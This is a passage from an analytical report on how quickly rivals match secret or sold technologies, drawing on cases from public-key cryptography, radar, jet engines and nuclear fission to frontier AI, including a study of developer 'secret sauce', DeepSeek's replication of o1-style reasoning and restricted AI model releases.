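1. The receiver chooses two large prime numbers, p and q, and multiplies them to get n.
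2. The receiver chooses a number e and calculates a number d such that ed leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1).
3. The receiver publishes n and e, and keeps d secret.
4. The sender turns the message into a number M and sends C, the remainder when M^e is divided by n.
5. The receiver recovers M as the remainder when C^d is divided by n.

Anyone who knew p and q could easily calculate d, but nobody has published a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover two sufficiently large primes from their product.

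Three employees of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, found the main ideas between 1970 and 1974. Academics in the United States later rediscovered them.

| Idea | At GCHQ | In public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret key is possible | James Ellis, January 1970 | Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, November 1976 | 6 years 10 months |
| Encryption using prime numbers | Clifford Cocks, November 1973 | Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, April 1977 | 3 years 5 months |
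| Agreeing on a secret key over an open line | Malcolm Williamson, January 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 2 years 10 months |

GCHQ kept its work secret for more than 20 years, until December 1997, and no good evidence has emerged that the Americans knew about the work. But GCHQ was the only group known to have each practical method for no more than three and a half years.

The mathematics behind RSA had been public since the eighteenth century, so shared science alone cannot explain why two groups found the algorithm within four years of each other. Lemley's emphasis on demand and new technology is more helpful. By the 1970s, computers could do the calculations, and networks were giving people outside governments a reason to want encryption.

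### Inventing a technology and fielding it

A country may gain little from inventing a technology independently. By 1939 Japanese engineers had built a powerful cavity magnetron, a device that generates the short waves needed for compact, precise radar. British physicists first ran theirs in February 1940. But Japanese warships carried no radar until 1942, and the army and navy developed their sets largely separately.

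Japan was also slow to use its own published science. Hidetsugu Yagi, a Japanese professor, described the Yagi aerial in an English-language publication in 1928. When Japanese troops captured Singapore in 1942, they reportedly found notes on British radar that mentioned a "Yagi" aerial and had to ask a prisoner what the word meant.

A late inventor can also catch up before the technology has much practical use. Britain first flew a jet nearly two years after Germany, but both countries had jet fighters in service by the summer of 1944. Germany was short of the metals needed for heat-resistant alloys, and its engines often lasted only 10 to 25 hours. The Soviet Union was further behind and bought British engines after the war. GCHQ made little practical use of public-key cryptography before outsiders discovered it, partly because the equipment of the time was too slow for the calculations.

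These cases suggest that shared science mainly shortens the time a rival needs to get the idea and build a first working example. Materials and organisation still affect how soon the rival can use the technology.

### Keeping the science itself secret

If public science helps rivals, a leader could try to stop publishing it. Physicists tried this with nuclear fission. German chemists published their discovery of fission in January 1939, and the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard soon urged his colleagues to keep further results secret. A French team refused, and in March and April it published evidence that fission releases extra neutrons, which made a chain reaction seem possible. Before the end of April, German scientists wrote to their government about nuclear explosives.

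In 1940, American physicists agreed to hold back papers on fission under a voluntary system organised by Gregory Breit. Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron, looked through foreign journals in early 1942 to see how others had responded to the discovery. He found nothing on fission, and the leading researchers in the field had stopped publishing on it. He concluded from their silence that the work had become secret because they were trying to build a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin in April.

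Flerov's letter may not have made much difference, because Soviet spies had been sending reports on the British bomb project since the autumn of 1941. But his inference did not depend on spies. When publication in an active field stops abruptly, any attentive rival can infer that the subject has become important.

The publication ban probably hid details better than it hid the idea of a bomb. The Americans kept the discovery of plutonium secret until after the war, but by July 1940 the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had worked out from published research that a reactor should produce a new element usable as an explosive.

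The Americans also withheld measurements showing that very pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, making it usable in a reactor. In 1941 a German physicist, probably working with impure graphite, concluded that graphite absorbed too many. The German programme relied instead on scarce heavy water. Historians disagree about how much this set Germany back, since some German scientists suspected impurities and the programme had many other problems. But the Germans might have avoided the mistake if they had read the American result.

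Cutting off a whole scientific community can have larger effects. Clancy describes research on the First World War, when enemy journals arrived more than a year late. The share of citations going to the other side's papers fell by 85%. The titles of the two sides' papers also became less alike with each year of war, so the scientists were not simply making the same discoveries in parallel.

The Cold War kept mathematicians apart for much longer. After it ended, Persi Diaconis of Harvard took a problem that had puzzled him for 20 years to a Soviet colleague and learned that Soviet scientists had worked extensively on such problems. American mathematicians began to cite Soviet papers far more often, but the total number of papers and the citations to them did not change much. This could mean that the most important results had already crossed the Iron Curtain, or that mathematicians on both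 sides had found them independently.

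## How much of the know-how behind frontier AI is public, secret or tacit?

Some of what frontier AI developers know is public, some is secret, and some is tacit, meaning that their staff have never written it down. A single leaked document can reveal a secret method but not tacit knowledge.

What a developer knows falls roughly into four groups:

- Published methods include the Transformer and most of the basic techniques for training a language model.
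- Trade secrets are methods that a developer could explain to a rival but doesn't, such as its exact mixture of training text or the latest changes to its algorithms.
- Data and training environments are what a model learns from. An environment is a practice task, such as a piece of software with a fault in it, together with a program that checks whether the model has succeeded.
- Skill in running large training jobs means keeping thousands of chips working together for months and judging which small experiments will still work at full size. Much of it is tacit.

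Rivals can buy much of the data. Qian points out that Chinese and American laboratories start from largely the same web pages, since only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese and platforms such as WeChat block other companies' crawlers. Later training needs specialised data and environments, and the Chinese industry that produces them is at an early stage. In *Open models recap*, a July 2026 podcast with Florian Brand, Lambert recalls that Chinese laboratories seemed to use little outside data when he and Brand visited in April. By July he was hearing of new Chinese suppliers and of laboratories that wanted to buy data. Brand doubts that the laboratories told them everything, but thinks that followers could catch up partly by buying the same data as the leaders, later and perhaps at a discount.

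The know-how for running a large training job is harder to buy. While training Llama 3.1-405B on about 16,000 chips, Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, mostly because of faulty hardware. A team that is slow to find and replace faulty parts wastes much of its compute. Other companies' manuals are of limited help, because each company has different machines.

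But people seem to learn this skill quickly. Brand describes Chinese research teams of two or three hundred people in their mid-twenties, all working to make one model good. A nuclear weapons designer needed five to ten years of training. DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025, according to Qian, and Moonshot was only three years old when Lambert ranked it third in the world. AI researchers may learn faster partly because their teams can run many small experiments a week, whereas weapons designers waited months for a test.

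Followers still have to run such experiments, even after reading the leaders' papers. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute for these experiments than for their final training runs.

### Publication since GPT-3

When OpenAI described GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the weights and training code private but published the model's size, its design and many of the training settings. EleutherAI, a mostly volunteer group, based its own model's settings on GPT-3's because it could not afford to search for better ones. In March 2023, OpenAI's report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size, compute, data and training methods, citing competition and safety. Google and Anthropic now reveal similarly little about how they train their best models.

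By contrast, China's frontier laboratories have openly published details of their models, with some exceptions, according to *Two Loops* (2026), a report from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China. The report adds that this openness helps the laboratories improve on each other's work faster. Publishing also benefits the laboratory itself, because researchers like to work where they can publish and outsiders can check its claims.

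American laboratories can read about Chinese methods but reveal few of their own. If reading papers were all that mattered, the American lead would be growing.

An open-weight release also leaves out the training data and any record of failed experiments. Rivals can't count on Chinese companies to keep releasing weights, either. In April 2026 Epoch AI saw signs that Alibaba was moving towards closed releases, although by July Alibaba had promised to release the weights of its next large model. Brand says that MiniMax has made its licences more restrictive.

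### How much is a secret method worth?

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much of a model's performance comes from know-how that only its developer has. The three researchers, who work at MIT, collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For each one they took the score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and estimated the training compute by multiplying the number of parameters by the amount of training text and then by six. They then fitted this equation:

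ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(c) + period + developer + model

Here y is the score, adjusted for guessing, and c is the training compute. The left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct answer. The period term captures advances shared across the industry, the developer term captures each developer's "secret sauce", and the model term captures the rest.

The estimate of β was 0.79, so ten times as much compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. An effect of size d from any other term is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(d/β). For the same compute and developer, models from the last period scored 0.69 higher than those from the first, so shared progress had the same effect as using 7.5 times as much compute.

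| Source of the differences between models | Share |
|---|---|
| Training compute | 32% |
| Developer | 14% |
| Progress shared by the industry | about 7% |
| The individual model | 47% |

The developer's share was between 14% and 18% in the main comparisons and as high as 34% in a narrower sample. All ten major developers used compute more efficiently than small developers did. DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient as the small developers, and Microsoft was about 60 times as efficient.

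Models from the same company also differed greatly. After adjusting for release date, the most efficient tenth of the major developers' models got at least 41 times as much from their compute as the least efficient tenth. Part of this spread probably comes from specialised models, which may do badly on a general test without being badly made. But even if only half of the spread (on a log scale) is real, a company with access to all its own secrets still produces models that differ sixfold in efficiency.

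### Does know-how matter at the frontier?

The study's best-known result is that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. This comes from just two models, Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30%, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 85%. GPT-4.5 used roughly 5,000 times as much compute. In log-odds it was 2.5 points ahead, and the equation divides this lead as follows:

| Source of GPT-4.5's lead | Log-odds |
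|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| OpenAI's advantage over Meta | +0.3 |
| The individual models | −1.3 |

Compute alone more than accounts for the lead, because GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's standards. The figure for GPT-4.5's compute is an outside estimate, but even if the true figure were a tenth as large, compute would still contribute 2.1 points. Compute remained the main cause of progress at the frontier when Mertens and colleagues left out models whose compute figures were outside estimates. It was also the main cause on a mathematics test.

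The result is more sensitive to β. Fitting the equation to only the 61 larger models from major developers lowers β to 0.47. At that value, 5,000 times as much compute accounts for about 1.7 points, or two-thirds of the lead. Compute would still explain most of the lead, but know-how would explain considerably more of it than the headline result suggests.

For smaller models, know-how clearly matters. The compute needed to score 15% on the test fell 50-fold among major developers, and secret and shared advances contributed about equally. However, the developer term also includes help a company got from stronger models. The 50-fold fall ends with a small model, Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by trimming a larger model and training the result on the larger model's outputs. Minitron's compute figure seems to leave out the compute used to train the larger model. The estimate of Microsoft's 60-fold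 advantage has a similar weakness, because Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text that OpenAI's models had generated.

The sample is also less varied than it looks, since 770 of its models derive from only 211 base models. It ends in March 2025, and it excludes reasoning models because the researchers didn't know how much compute those models use while answering.

The study also cannot show whether American leaders have better secrets than Chinese followers, because its estimate for OpenAI is so uncertain that the company may have had no efficiency advantage over DeepSeek at all. In the central estimates, OpenAI is about 4.6 times as efficient. If effective compute grows 15- to 30-fold a year, that advantage equals five to seven months of progress, nearly the whole of the average Chinese lag.

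### What DeepSeek needed to match o1

Reasoning models are a better test of how long a secret lasts, because OpenAI hid its method and DeepSeek later published one that worked. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days later. The lag of eight and a half months given earlier is longer because it runs to the updated R1.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) disclosed the general idea behind o1. The company had used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, to improve the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers. On a mathematics competition for American school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems at the first attempt, compared with 12% for its predecessor. Charts showed that the score rose steadily as OpenAI trained the model for longer and as the model spent longer thinking.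 But OpenAI did not reveal its algorithm or data, and it hid the chains of thought from users.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company's paper, gave a recipe. With some details from *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that has since been updated, it went roughly as follows:

1. DeepSeek took its existing language model, V3, and trained it on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning.
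2. It gave the model problems with answers that a program could check, and rewarded it for correct answers, the right format and sticking to one language.
3. It had the model generate many answers, kept the best, mixed them with other material to make about 800,000 examples, and trained the model on those.
4. It ran a second round of reinforcement learning on all kinds of request, this time also rewarding the answers that people were likely to prefer.

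DeepSeek used a reinforcement learning method called GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and each answer gets the score (r − mean) / standard deviation, where r is its reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and two answers out of eight are right, the right answers score +1.7 and the wrong ones −0.6.

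DeepSeek could have developed a reasoning model like o1 in three ways. First, it may already have been working on the same approach. It published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before o1, and had used it to train a model in mathematics. Moonshot announced its own reasoning model on the same day as R1, so DeepSeek was not the only Chinese laboratory with the necessary skills.

It may also have needed only the hint that the idea worked. Epoch AI suggests a "four minute mile" effect, in which other laboratories pursue an idea once somebody has shown that it works. Its example is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months despite limited public information. OpenAI's charts were a particularly good hint because they showed that more training of this kind would keep improving results. This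 would explain why several laboratories released reasoning models in the months after o1 but not before.

Copying o1's outputs is the least likely explanation for the central method. OpenAI hid the chains of thought, giving "competitive advantage" as one reason, and Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, takes this to mean that it wanted to stop rivals from training on them. DeepSeek also trained a version called R1-Zero that skipped the examples in step 1 and learned to reason only from having its answers checked, though its output mixed languages and was hard to read. Academic researchers soon reproduced the basic effect in much smaller models, so the method does not depend on OpenAI's data. OpenAI's outputs may still have helped elsewhere, for instance through the web pages in V3's training text.

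DeepSeek probably succeeded because of both its own earlier work and the hint. Only its internal records could show how much each contributed. Either way, keeping the details secret gained OpenAI a few months at most.

### What researchers take with them

Researchers who change employers can take both secret and tacit knowledge with them. Qian argues that China gains little this way, because few Chinese researchers leave the United States. Her main evidence is *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), which traced 100 researchers of Chinese origin. All worked at American institutions in 2019 and had papers accepted that year at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere.

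Ten departures in six years is a low rate, but one of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot. Another founded a start-up, two took senior jobs at large technology companies and five became professors at leading universities. Because one person can make such a difference, the number of departures is a poor measure of this channel's importance.

The sample is also a poor guide to the knowledge people take with them. Nearly half of those who stayed are professors, and the researchers were chosen for their work in 2019, before GPT-3. An engineer who left OpenAI last year would know far more that is useful today.

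*归国者*, a Business Times article about returning researchers, lists more recent moves of that kind. A vice-president of Google DeepMind joined ByteDance, an OpenAI researcher became Tencent's chief AI scientist, and a former leader of reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models went to Alibaba. The Greek news site InfoCom reports that recruiters counted more than thirty such senior moves to China in the year to April 2026, up from fewer than ten the year before.

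China also keeps more of the researchers it educates than it used to. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* reports that China's share of top AI researchers rose from 27% in 2022 to 41% in 2025, while the American share fell from 46% to 34%. The figures come from the think tank Carnegie China, which sampled NeurIPS authors and also found that 69% of those with first degrees from China now work there, up from 57%. But American laboratories publish less than before, so many of their best people have probably dropped out of the sample.

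Estimates of the pay gap between Chinese and American laboratories differ widely. Qian puts Chinese salaries at roughly an eighth of American ones. Epoch AI finds that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek after adjusting for living costs, and the director of Carnegie China thinks Chinese pay is now fairly close to Silicon Valley's. These estimates may cover researchers of different ranks. Qian and Epoch both think American laboratories remain more attractive. Compute is part of the appeal, since researchers with more of it can try more ideas.

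The Chinese government acts as if people are important to AI know-how. When the AI company Manus moved from China to Singapore, Chinese regulators concluded that it had harmed the national interest by taking 40 core technical staff and their data abroad. The authorities reportedly barred its chief executive and chief scientist from leaving the country. MiroMind, another company with staff abroad, then banned its Chinese and international operations from sharing code with each other.

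### Trade secrets in court

Within the United States, the law does little to stop know-how from moving between companies. California, where many AI companies are based, generally doesn't enforce agreements not to work for a competitor, so a company that loses staff usually has to prove that they took specific secrets.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, after eight xAI employees had moved there. It claimed that they had taken source code for its Grok chatbot. According to IANS's *Musk's xAI alleges theft of trade secrets in lawsuit against OpenAI*, xAI was also trying to protect its methods for launching data centres. By the end, according to Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later*, the case rested on one recruiting presentation. xAI alleged that an engineer, Xuechen Li, had revealed in it how xAI applied reinforcement learning and other late-stage training to Grok 4.

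A federal judge dismissed the case on 15 June 2026. *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that she found xAI had not shown that Li disclosed any secrets or that OpenAI had induced him to. She also held that a company does not misappropriate a secret by passively receiving it. *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on* (Blumberg) reports that xAI plans to appeal.

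The ruling does not settle whether OpenAI learned anything. But xAI itself claimed that a job candidate could convey its valuable methods in a talk, which would make them explicit knowledge. If the ruling stands, a company will have little recourse against a rival whose recruits volunteer what they know.

### Closer to published physics than to a chip factory

The basic methods of AI spread through publication, as physics does. Once DeepSeek had described R1, any laboratory with enough compute could try the same method. The information that leading developers keep secret is more like the drawings of the first atomic bomb. Rivals can use it if they get it, and can often work out the main ideas without it. As with the bomb, the most useful thing for a rival to know may be that the technology is possible.

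Tacit knowledge probably delays AI rivals less than it delayed makers of nuclear weapons or chips. Intel had to match the bends in its pipes when it moved a manufacturing process between factories, whereas an AI developer can copy its code exactly. A failed training experiment also costs less than a failed nuclear test. AI is most like chipmaking in the largest training runs, where engineers have to solve problems that appear only at full scale. A rival without much compute gets little practice at solving them.

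Specialists disagree about who the remaining know-how favours. Epoch AI thinks the leaders probably have the best researchers, and points out that OpenAI and Google developed Transformer-based language models, reasoning models, and the laws relating compute to performance. Mertens and colleagues think technology may spread more slowly than people often assume, because part of the efficiency gain is proprietary.

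Lambert has moved towards the opposite view. He had expected the gap between closed and open-weight models to widen as training became more expensive, but he now suspects that Chinese laboratories get more from each dollar. He isn't sure why, but the cause could be better-prepared staff, lower costs or subsidies. A Moonshot engineer told him that it helps to be catching up rather than pushing the frontier. If the engineer is right, the advantage should shrink as Moonshot approaches the lead. Testing any of these views would require knowing how much compute each model took, including failed experiments, and most developers keep that secret too.

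## Does a technology spread faster when it is sold than when it is classified?

Technologies sold openly usually reach rivals sooner than classified ones. But governments tend to classify technologies that are already hard to build, so sale itself probably explains less of the difference than it seems to.

### How a sale helps rivals

A buyer can measure a product and take it apart. Cheung, Lucyshyn and Rigilano (2019) note in *The Role of Technology Transfers in China’s Defense Technological and Industrial Development* that doing so is widely accepted if the buyer obtained the product legitimately, whereas export controls keep potential adversaries from buying weapons. Some sellers also teach their customers. Under "know-how" contracts, foreign firms gave Japanese and South Korean companies blueprints, staff exchanges and access to manufacturing methods.

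Suppliers spread a technology too, because a company that makes a part or machine for the leader usually wants other customers. For instance, TSMC could buy the same EUV machines as Intel. Staff also take what they know to new employers, and a profitable product attracts competitors.

Weapons technology spreads less easily by these routes. *The Diffusion of Military Technology* (Schmid, 2017) reviews studies that explain why. American defence contractors must follow costly accounting rules, so few companies enter the business and few leave it. A military product may stay in use for decades, while civilian firms replace theirs within one to several years, which gives competitors more chances to enter. Secrecy rules and export controls also restrict what contractors can tell anyone else.

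### How soon competitors appear

In 1985 Mansfield published a survey of 100 American firms on how quickly their secrets leaked. In *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, he describes another study, on the cost and time of legally imitating 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986* (Agarwal and Gort, 2001) measures how long 46 major products were on the market before competitors began to enter.

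| What the studies measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Time for rivals to learn of a decision to develop something | 12 to 18 months |
| Time for rivals to learn in detail how a new product or process works | About a year |
| Imitator's cost as a share of the innovator's | 65% |
| Imitator's development time as a share of the innovator's | 70% |
| Successful patented products imitated within four years | 60% |
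| Time to first competitor, around 1900 | Almost 33 years |
| Time to first competitor, products of 1967–86 | 3.4 years |

Only the last two rows are replication lags. Mansfield timed imitators from the start of their own research, so his figures leave out any delay before they began. Suppose an innovator takes three years to develop a product. An imitator that starts a year after the launch, once the details have leaked, and needs 70% as long will have its own product about three years after the launch. An imitator that hears of the project 12 to 18 months after it begins, starts immediately and takes the full three years will finish only 12 to 18 months behind. Learning early what the leader is working on can therefore help an imitator more than having a finished product to copy.

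Imitation times and costs also varied widely around these averages. For about half of Mansfield's products, the imitator took either less than 40% as long as the innovator or longer than the innovator. About one product in seven cost at least as much to imitate as to invent, often because the innovator had know-how that its patents did not reveal. Buying such a product gives a customer very little of that know-how.

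For about half of the innovations, patents delayed competitors by less than a few months. The firms estimated that a patent raised the cost of imitating a typical patented product by 11%, but by about 30% for prescription drugs, whose composition is often easy to work out. Some companies preferred to make their products hard to examine. Electronics firms, for example, sometimes sealed theirs in epoxy resin.

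Selling a product does not guarantee that competitors will follow quickly. Every product in Agarwal and Gort's sample was on the market, yet the average wait for a competitor fell roughly tenfold over the century. Something else must have changed, such as the number of firms able to compete or how quickly information and skilled people moved.

American companies selling new products in 1967–86 had about as long without a competitor as the United States had with its most secret weapons. The Soviet Union followed with its own atomic bomb after 4.1 years and its own hydrogen bomb after 3.1. But the Soviet Union was making an enormous effort, while a company may wait to enter a market until it can see a profit. A determined rival can apparently overcome most of the delay that secrecy causes.

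Published science spreads faster still. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* uses citations to estimate how long ideas take to move between companies and finds a typical lag of 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology.

### The engine that Britain sold to the Soviet Union

In 1946 Clement Attlee's government let Rolls-Royce sell jet engines to the Soviet Union, including the Nene, one of the most powerful in the world. Britain needed export earnings and hoped for better relations with Moscow. The Soviet Union bought a few dozen engines. Its first jet fighters used copies of German wartime engines, which were weaker than the Nene and wore out quickly.

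The prototype of the Soviet MiG-15 fighter flew with an imported Nene engine in December 1947. Soviet engineers meanwhile copied the engine without a licence, although they had trouble reproducing its heat-resistant metals. MiG-15s with the Soviet copy entered service in 1949, about three years after the sale. They appeared over Korea in November 1950 and were faster than most of the aircraft they met.

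The American company Pratt & Whitney bought a licence to make the Nene, a British jet engine. The US Navy's Panther fighter, which used this engine, first flew less than six weeks before the Soviet MiG-15, and both entered service in 1949. When a Panther shot down a MiG-15 in November 1950, both aircraft were using versions of the Nene.

The Soviet Union, with only the engines, took about as long to field a fighter as the United States did with the maker's permission and help. But this is weaker evidence of how much time the sale saved the Soviet Union, which already had jet aircraft and was developing its own engines. The MiG-15's performance also depended heavily on its swept wings. The sale probably gave the Soviet Union a good fighter a few years earlier at most.

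A buyer also has to be able to use what it buys. In 1975 China agreed to buy another Rolls-Royce engine, the Spey, and a licence to make it, but it did not put its own version into regular production until the early 2000s. Cheung and colleagues argue that a country needs "absorptive capacity", the ability to recognise useful foreign knowledge and put it to work. The Soviet Union had already built aircraft engines in huge numbers during the war, whereas China's aircraft industry was far less advanced.

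### What wartime secrecy orders achieved

During the Second World War the US patent office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 inventions secret, about one in 25 of the patent applications it received. An inventor who disobeyed could go to prison for two years. At the end of November 1945 the government lifted nearly all the remaining orders at once. Gross (2022) used this change to study the orders' effects in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*.

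Gross first looked at whether the secrecy orders had kept inventions secret. He took 1,143 words that first appeared in a patent title during the war, nearly 100 of them from secret applications, and traced their use in other patents and in books. Until 1945 the words from secret applications spread no faster than the others, but then their use jumped and stayed higher. Since the secret inventions were the more important ones, their words would probably have spread sooner without the orders.

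The secrecy orders also kept products off the market. About 10% of the new chemical terms from ordinary patents appeared in Du Pont's product catalogues. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 or 1946 catalogues, but by 1949 there was no significant difference between the two groups.

This is good evidence that the orders kept inventions out of public view, but not that they kept Germany or the Soviet Union from learning about them. Radar was among the fields with the highest share of secret patents, and Germany had built radar independently before the war. A foreign government could also use spies, whose reports would not appear in the books Gross searched.

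Secrecy also hurt innovation at home. Companies that received many secrecy orders were more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, an effect that lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small companies and those without government research contracts, which could neither sell their inventions nor count on the government to buy them. Later inventors also built less on patents that had been secret for longer. This gap was clearest in patents filed three or four years afterwards and then faded, so Gross thinks the country lost a generation of follow-on inventions but did not permanently lose the original ideas.

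A leader could therefore slow its rivals and still lose some of its lead if secrecy slowed its own inventors nearly as much. For example, some wartime contractors worried that foreign companies would reach the world market first while American firms waited for permission to sell.

### Military patents and stolen secrets

After allowing for other influences, Schmid found no significant difference between how often later patents cited patents from organisations that serve the armed forces and how often they cited civilian ones. This does not support the common view that military technology spreads slowly. Whether a government agency or a company owned the military patent did not matter either.

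Schmid's data cover only patents that other inventors can read, so they leave out classified technologies, including those that governments guard most closely. They can show only that military inventions spread normally once their owners disclose them. The citations also include those by the original owner's countrymen, and a rival could cite a patent without coming close to matching the weapon. Together with Gross's findings, the result suggests that secrecy slows the spread of an idea more than military purpose does.

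Rivals can also steal classified technology. Cheung and colleagues cite a 1985 CIA assessment that more than 5,000 Soviet military research projects a year were benefiting from Western technology, some of it legally acquired. The CIA judged that stolen technology could save up to five years on a project at an early stage and up to two on one at an advanced stage. The agency had an interest in making the threat look serious, but it worked from classified Soviet documents. Most classified programmes take longer than five years, so theft may shorten a rival's lag considerably and still leave it with years of work.

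### Why secret technologies would spread differently anyway

A difference in lags between classified and commercial technologies may not be due to secrecy, because officials do not choose at random what to classify. Gross found that secret patents eventually received more than one and a half times as many citations as other patents from the same field and year, which suggests that officials picked out the more important inventions.

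This selection can distort the comparison in either direction. If governments classify what is hard to build, rivals will be slow to match it whether or not it is secret, and secrecy will look more effective than it is. If they classify what is valuable, rivals will try harder to match it, which shortens the lag and makes secrecy look less effective than it is. The atomic bomb was both hard to build and valuable. It would have spread slowly even if the United States had published the drawings, because fissile material was so hard to make. But the Soviet Union also spent far more on copying it than it would have spent on a less valuable technology.

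Commercial samples are also biased, because they include only products that somebody thought worth selling. A company that expects rivals to copy a product immediately may never launch it, and a government is more willing to export a weapon it expects to replace soon.

Gross partly avoids the problem by comparing secret patents with one another. Officials seem to have applied much the same standard for secrecy throughout the war, but inventors who filed early had to keep quiet for years, while those who filed in 1945 waited only months. Among companies without government research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940. This is better evidence than a comparison of bombs with consumer goods, but it concerns the spread of ideas among American inventors in the 1940s and 1950s. Secrecy could have a larger or smaller effect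 on a hostile state.

Secrecy can also fail completely when others discover the same thing independently, as happened with public-key cryptography, so it probably works best for details that a rival would need long experiments to find.

### When a leader should hold back

Using a technology can reveal it as surely as selling it does. In *America Needs a New 'Dreadnought Strategy'*, Blanken (2017) argues that the United States could prevent the rise of dangerous rivals by slowing its own military research and development. He has also worked with Jason Lepore on a formal model of when a leader should withhold a technology.

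A simplified calculation, separate from theirs, shows what the decision depends on. Suppose that a technology is worth *a* a month to the leader while it alone uses it, and costs the leader *c* a month once a rival has it too. The rival will match it after *S* months if the leader uses or sells it openly, and after *W* months if the leader hides it. Hiding it gives up *aS* in benefits but postpones the harm by *W − S* months, so the leader should hide it if:

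c(W − S) > aS

If open use gives a three-year lead and secrecy would extend it to six years, secrecy is worthwhile whenever a month of harm outweighs a month of benefit. If secrecy would add only six months, a month of harm has to be six times as large as a month of benefit.

Britain had the most to lose from building the Dreadnought, since it owned the largest fleet of older battleships. But other navies already had the same idea, so holding back would not have protected that fleet for long.

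The calculation leaves out the chance that a hidden technology gives its owner a decisive surprise later, and the experience the owner loses by holding it back. A navy will not learn how to use a new ship that it does not build, and a company without customers will not find out what is wrong with its product.

### Restricted AI models

Customers of the leading AI developers can send questions to a model and read its answers, but cannot inspect its weights. This hides the technology more effectively than sealing a circuit in resin, but a rival can still study the model's behaviour and train its own model on the outputs it buys.

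In 2026 developers began to limit access as well. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners and later temporarily withdrew Claude Fable 5. OpenAI restricted the cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra, and Google began with a limited launch of Gemini 4 Argon. These limits seem aimed mainly at preventing misuse, particularly cyber attacks, and any delay to rival developers is probably a side effect.

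The table compares how far each arrangement leaves open the four routes by which sale spreads a technology.

| Route | Classified weapon | AI model on general sale | AI model for selected customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers examine it | Only if captured or stolen | They see its outputs | A few see its outputs |
| Suppliers serve rivals | Government restricts this | Data and cloud companies often can | No change |
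| Staff change employers | Secrecy laws still bind them | They move fairly freely | No change |
| Profit attracts competitors | Mostly through government contracts | Strongly | Still strongly |

Limiting customers therefore makes AI more like a classified technology on only one of the four routes. The most useful information also stays public, because developers announce their restricted models and often publish test scores. A rival learns that the capability is possible and roughly how large the advance was, as DeepSeek did from OpenAI's charts for o1. A government that treated a model like a nuclear weapon would try to hide the model's existence, control suppliers and stop engineers from taking jobs elsewhere.

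One advantage of selling access rather than a machine is that the seller can revoke access later. Rolls-Royce could not recall its engines once they had reached Moscow. An AI developer can block a customer or withdraw a model within hours, though it cannot erase what customers have already learned or saved.

Restricting an AI model is expensive for the seller because models go out of date quickly. Mansfield found that companies were willing to invent products that others could imitate, largely because they expected to make a profit in the few years before competitors arrived. An AI developer has far less time, since the median leader on the ECI has been overtaken after about seven weeks. If a developer restricts a model for three months, a competitor may be selling a better one before the restricted model reaches most customers. The developer also loses those customers' complaints and suggestions,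 which help improve the next version.

A developer that is short of compute may lose less from a limited launch than it seems. It has to turn some customers away anyway, and a limited launch lets it choose the ones who pay most or cause the least worry. This could explain part of the trend towards restricted releases.

The earlier formula suggests how much harm a rival's model would have to do to justify restriction if the only purpose were to delay rivals. Chinese developers have recently taken eight or nine months to match openly sold American models. If withholding a model entirely would stretch eight months to ten, the monthly harm from a rival's model would have to be four times the monthly benefit of selling. Selling only to selected customers would lower that threshold to about 2.75 times if they brought in a quarter of the revenue for all ten months. The two extra months are a guess,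 and a shorter delay would raise both thresholds steeply.

The developer collects the revenue from its models, but most of the harm would fall on other people. A company deciding alone will therefore tend to restrict its models less than its government would like, unless it fears lawsuits, new regulation or damage to its reputation. If it restricts its models and its competitors do not, it loses customers to them without keeping the capability scarce.

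Nobody yet knows whether the restrictions have lengthened the lag. A slow Chinese response to Mythos Preview would be weak evidence that they had, because Anthropic restricted the model for being unusually capable, and that would also make it harder to match. Classified weapons are hard to compare with commercial products for the same reason. A better test would compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more widely in the same month and which made a similarly large jump in cyber capability. If the two models prove about equally strong, and rivals match GPT-5.5's cyber skills much sooner, limited access will be a plausible reason for the difference.

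## What can a rival do with a copy?

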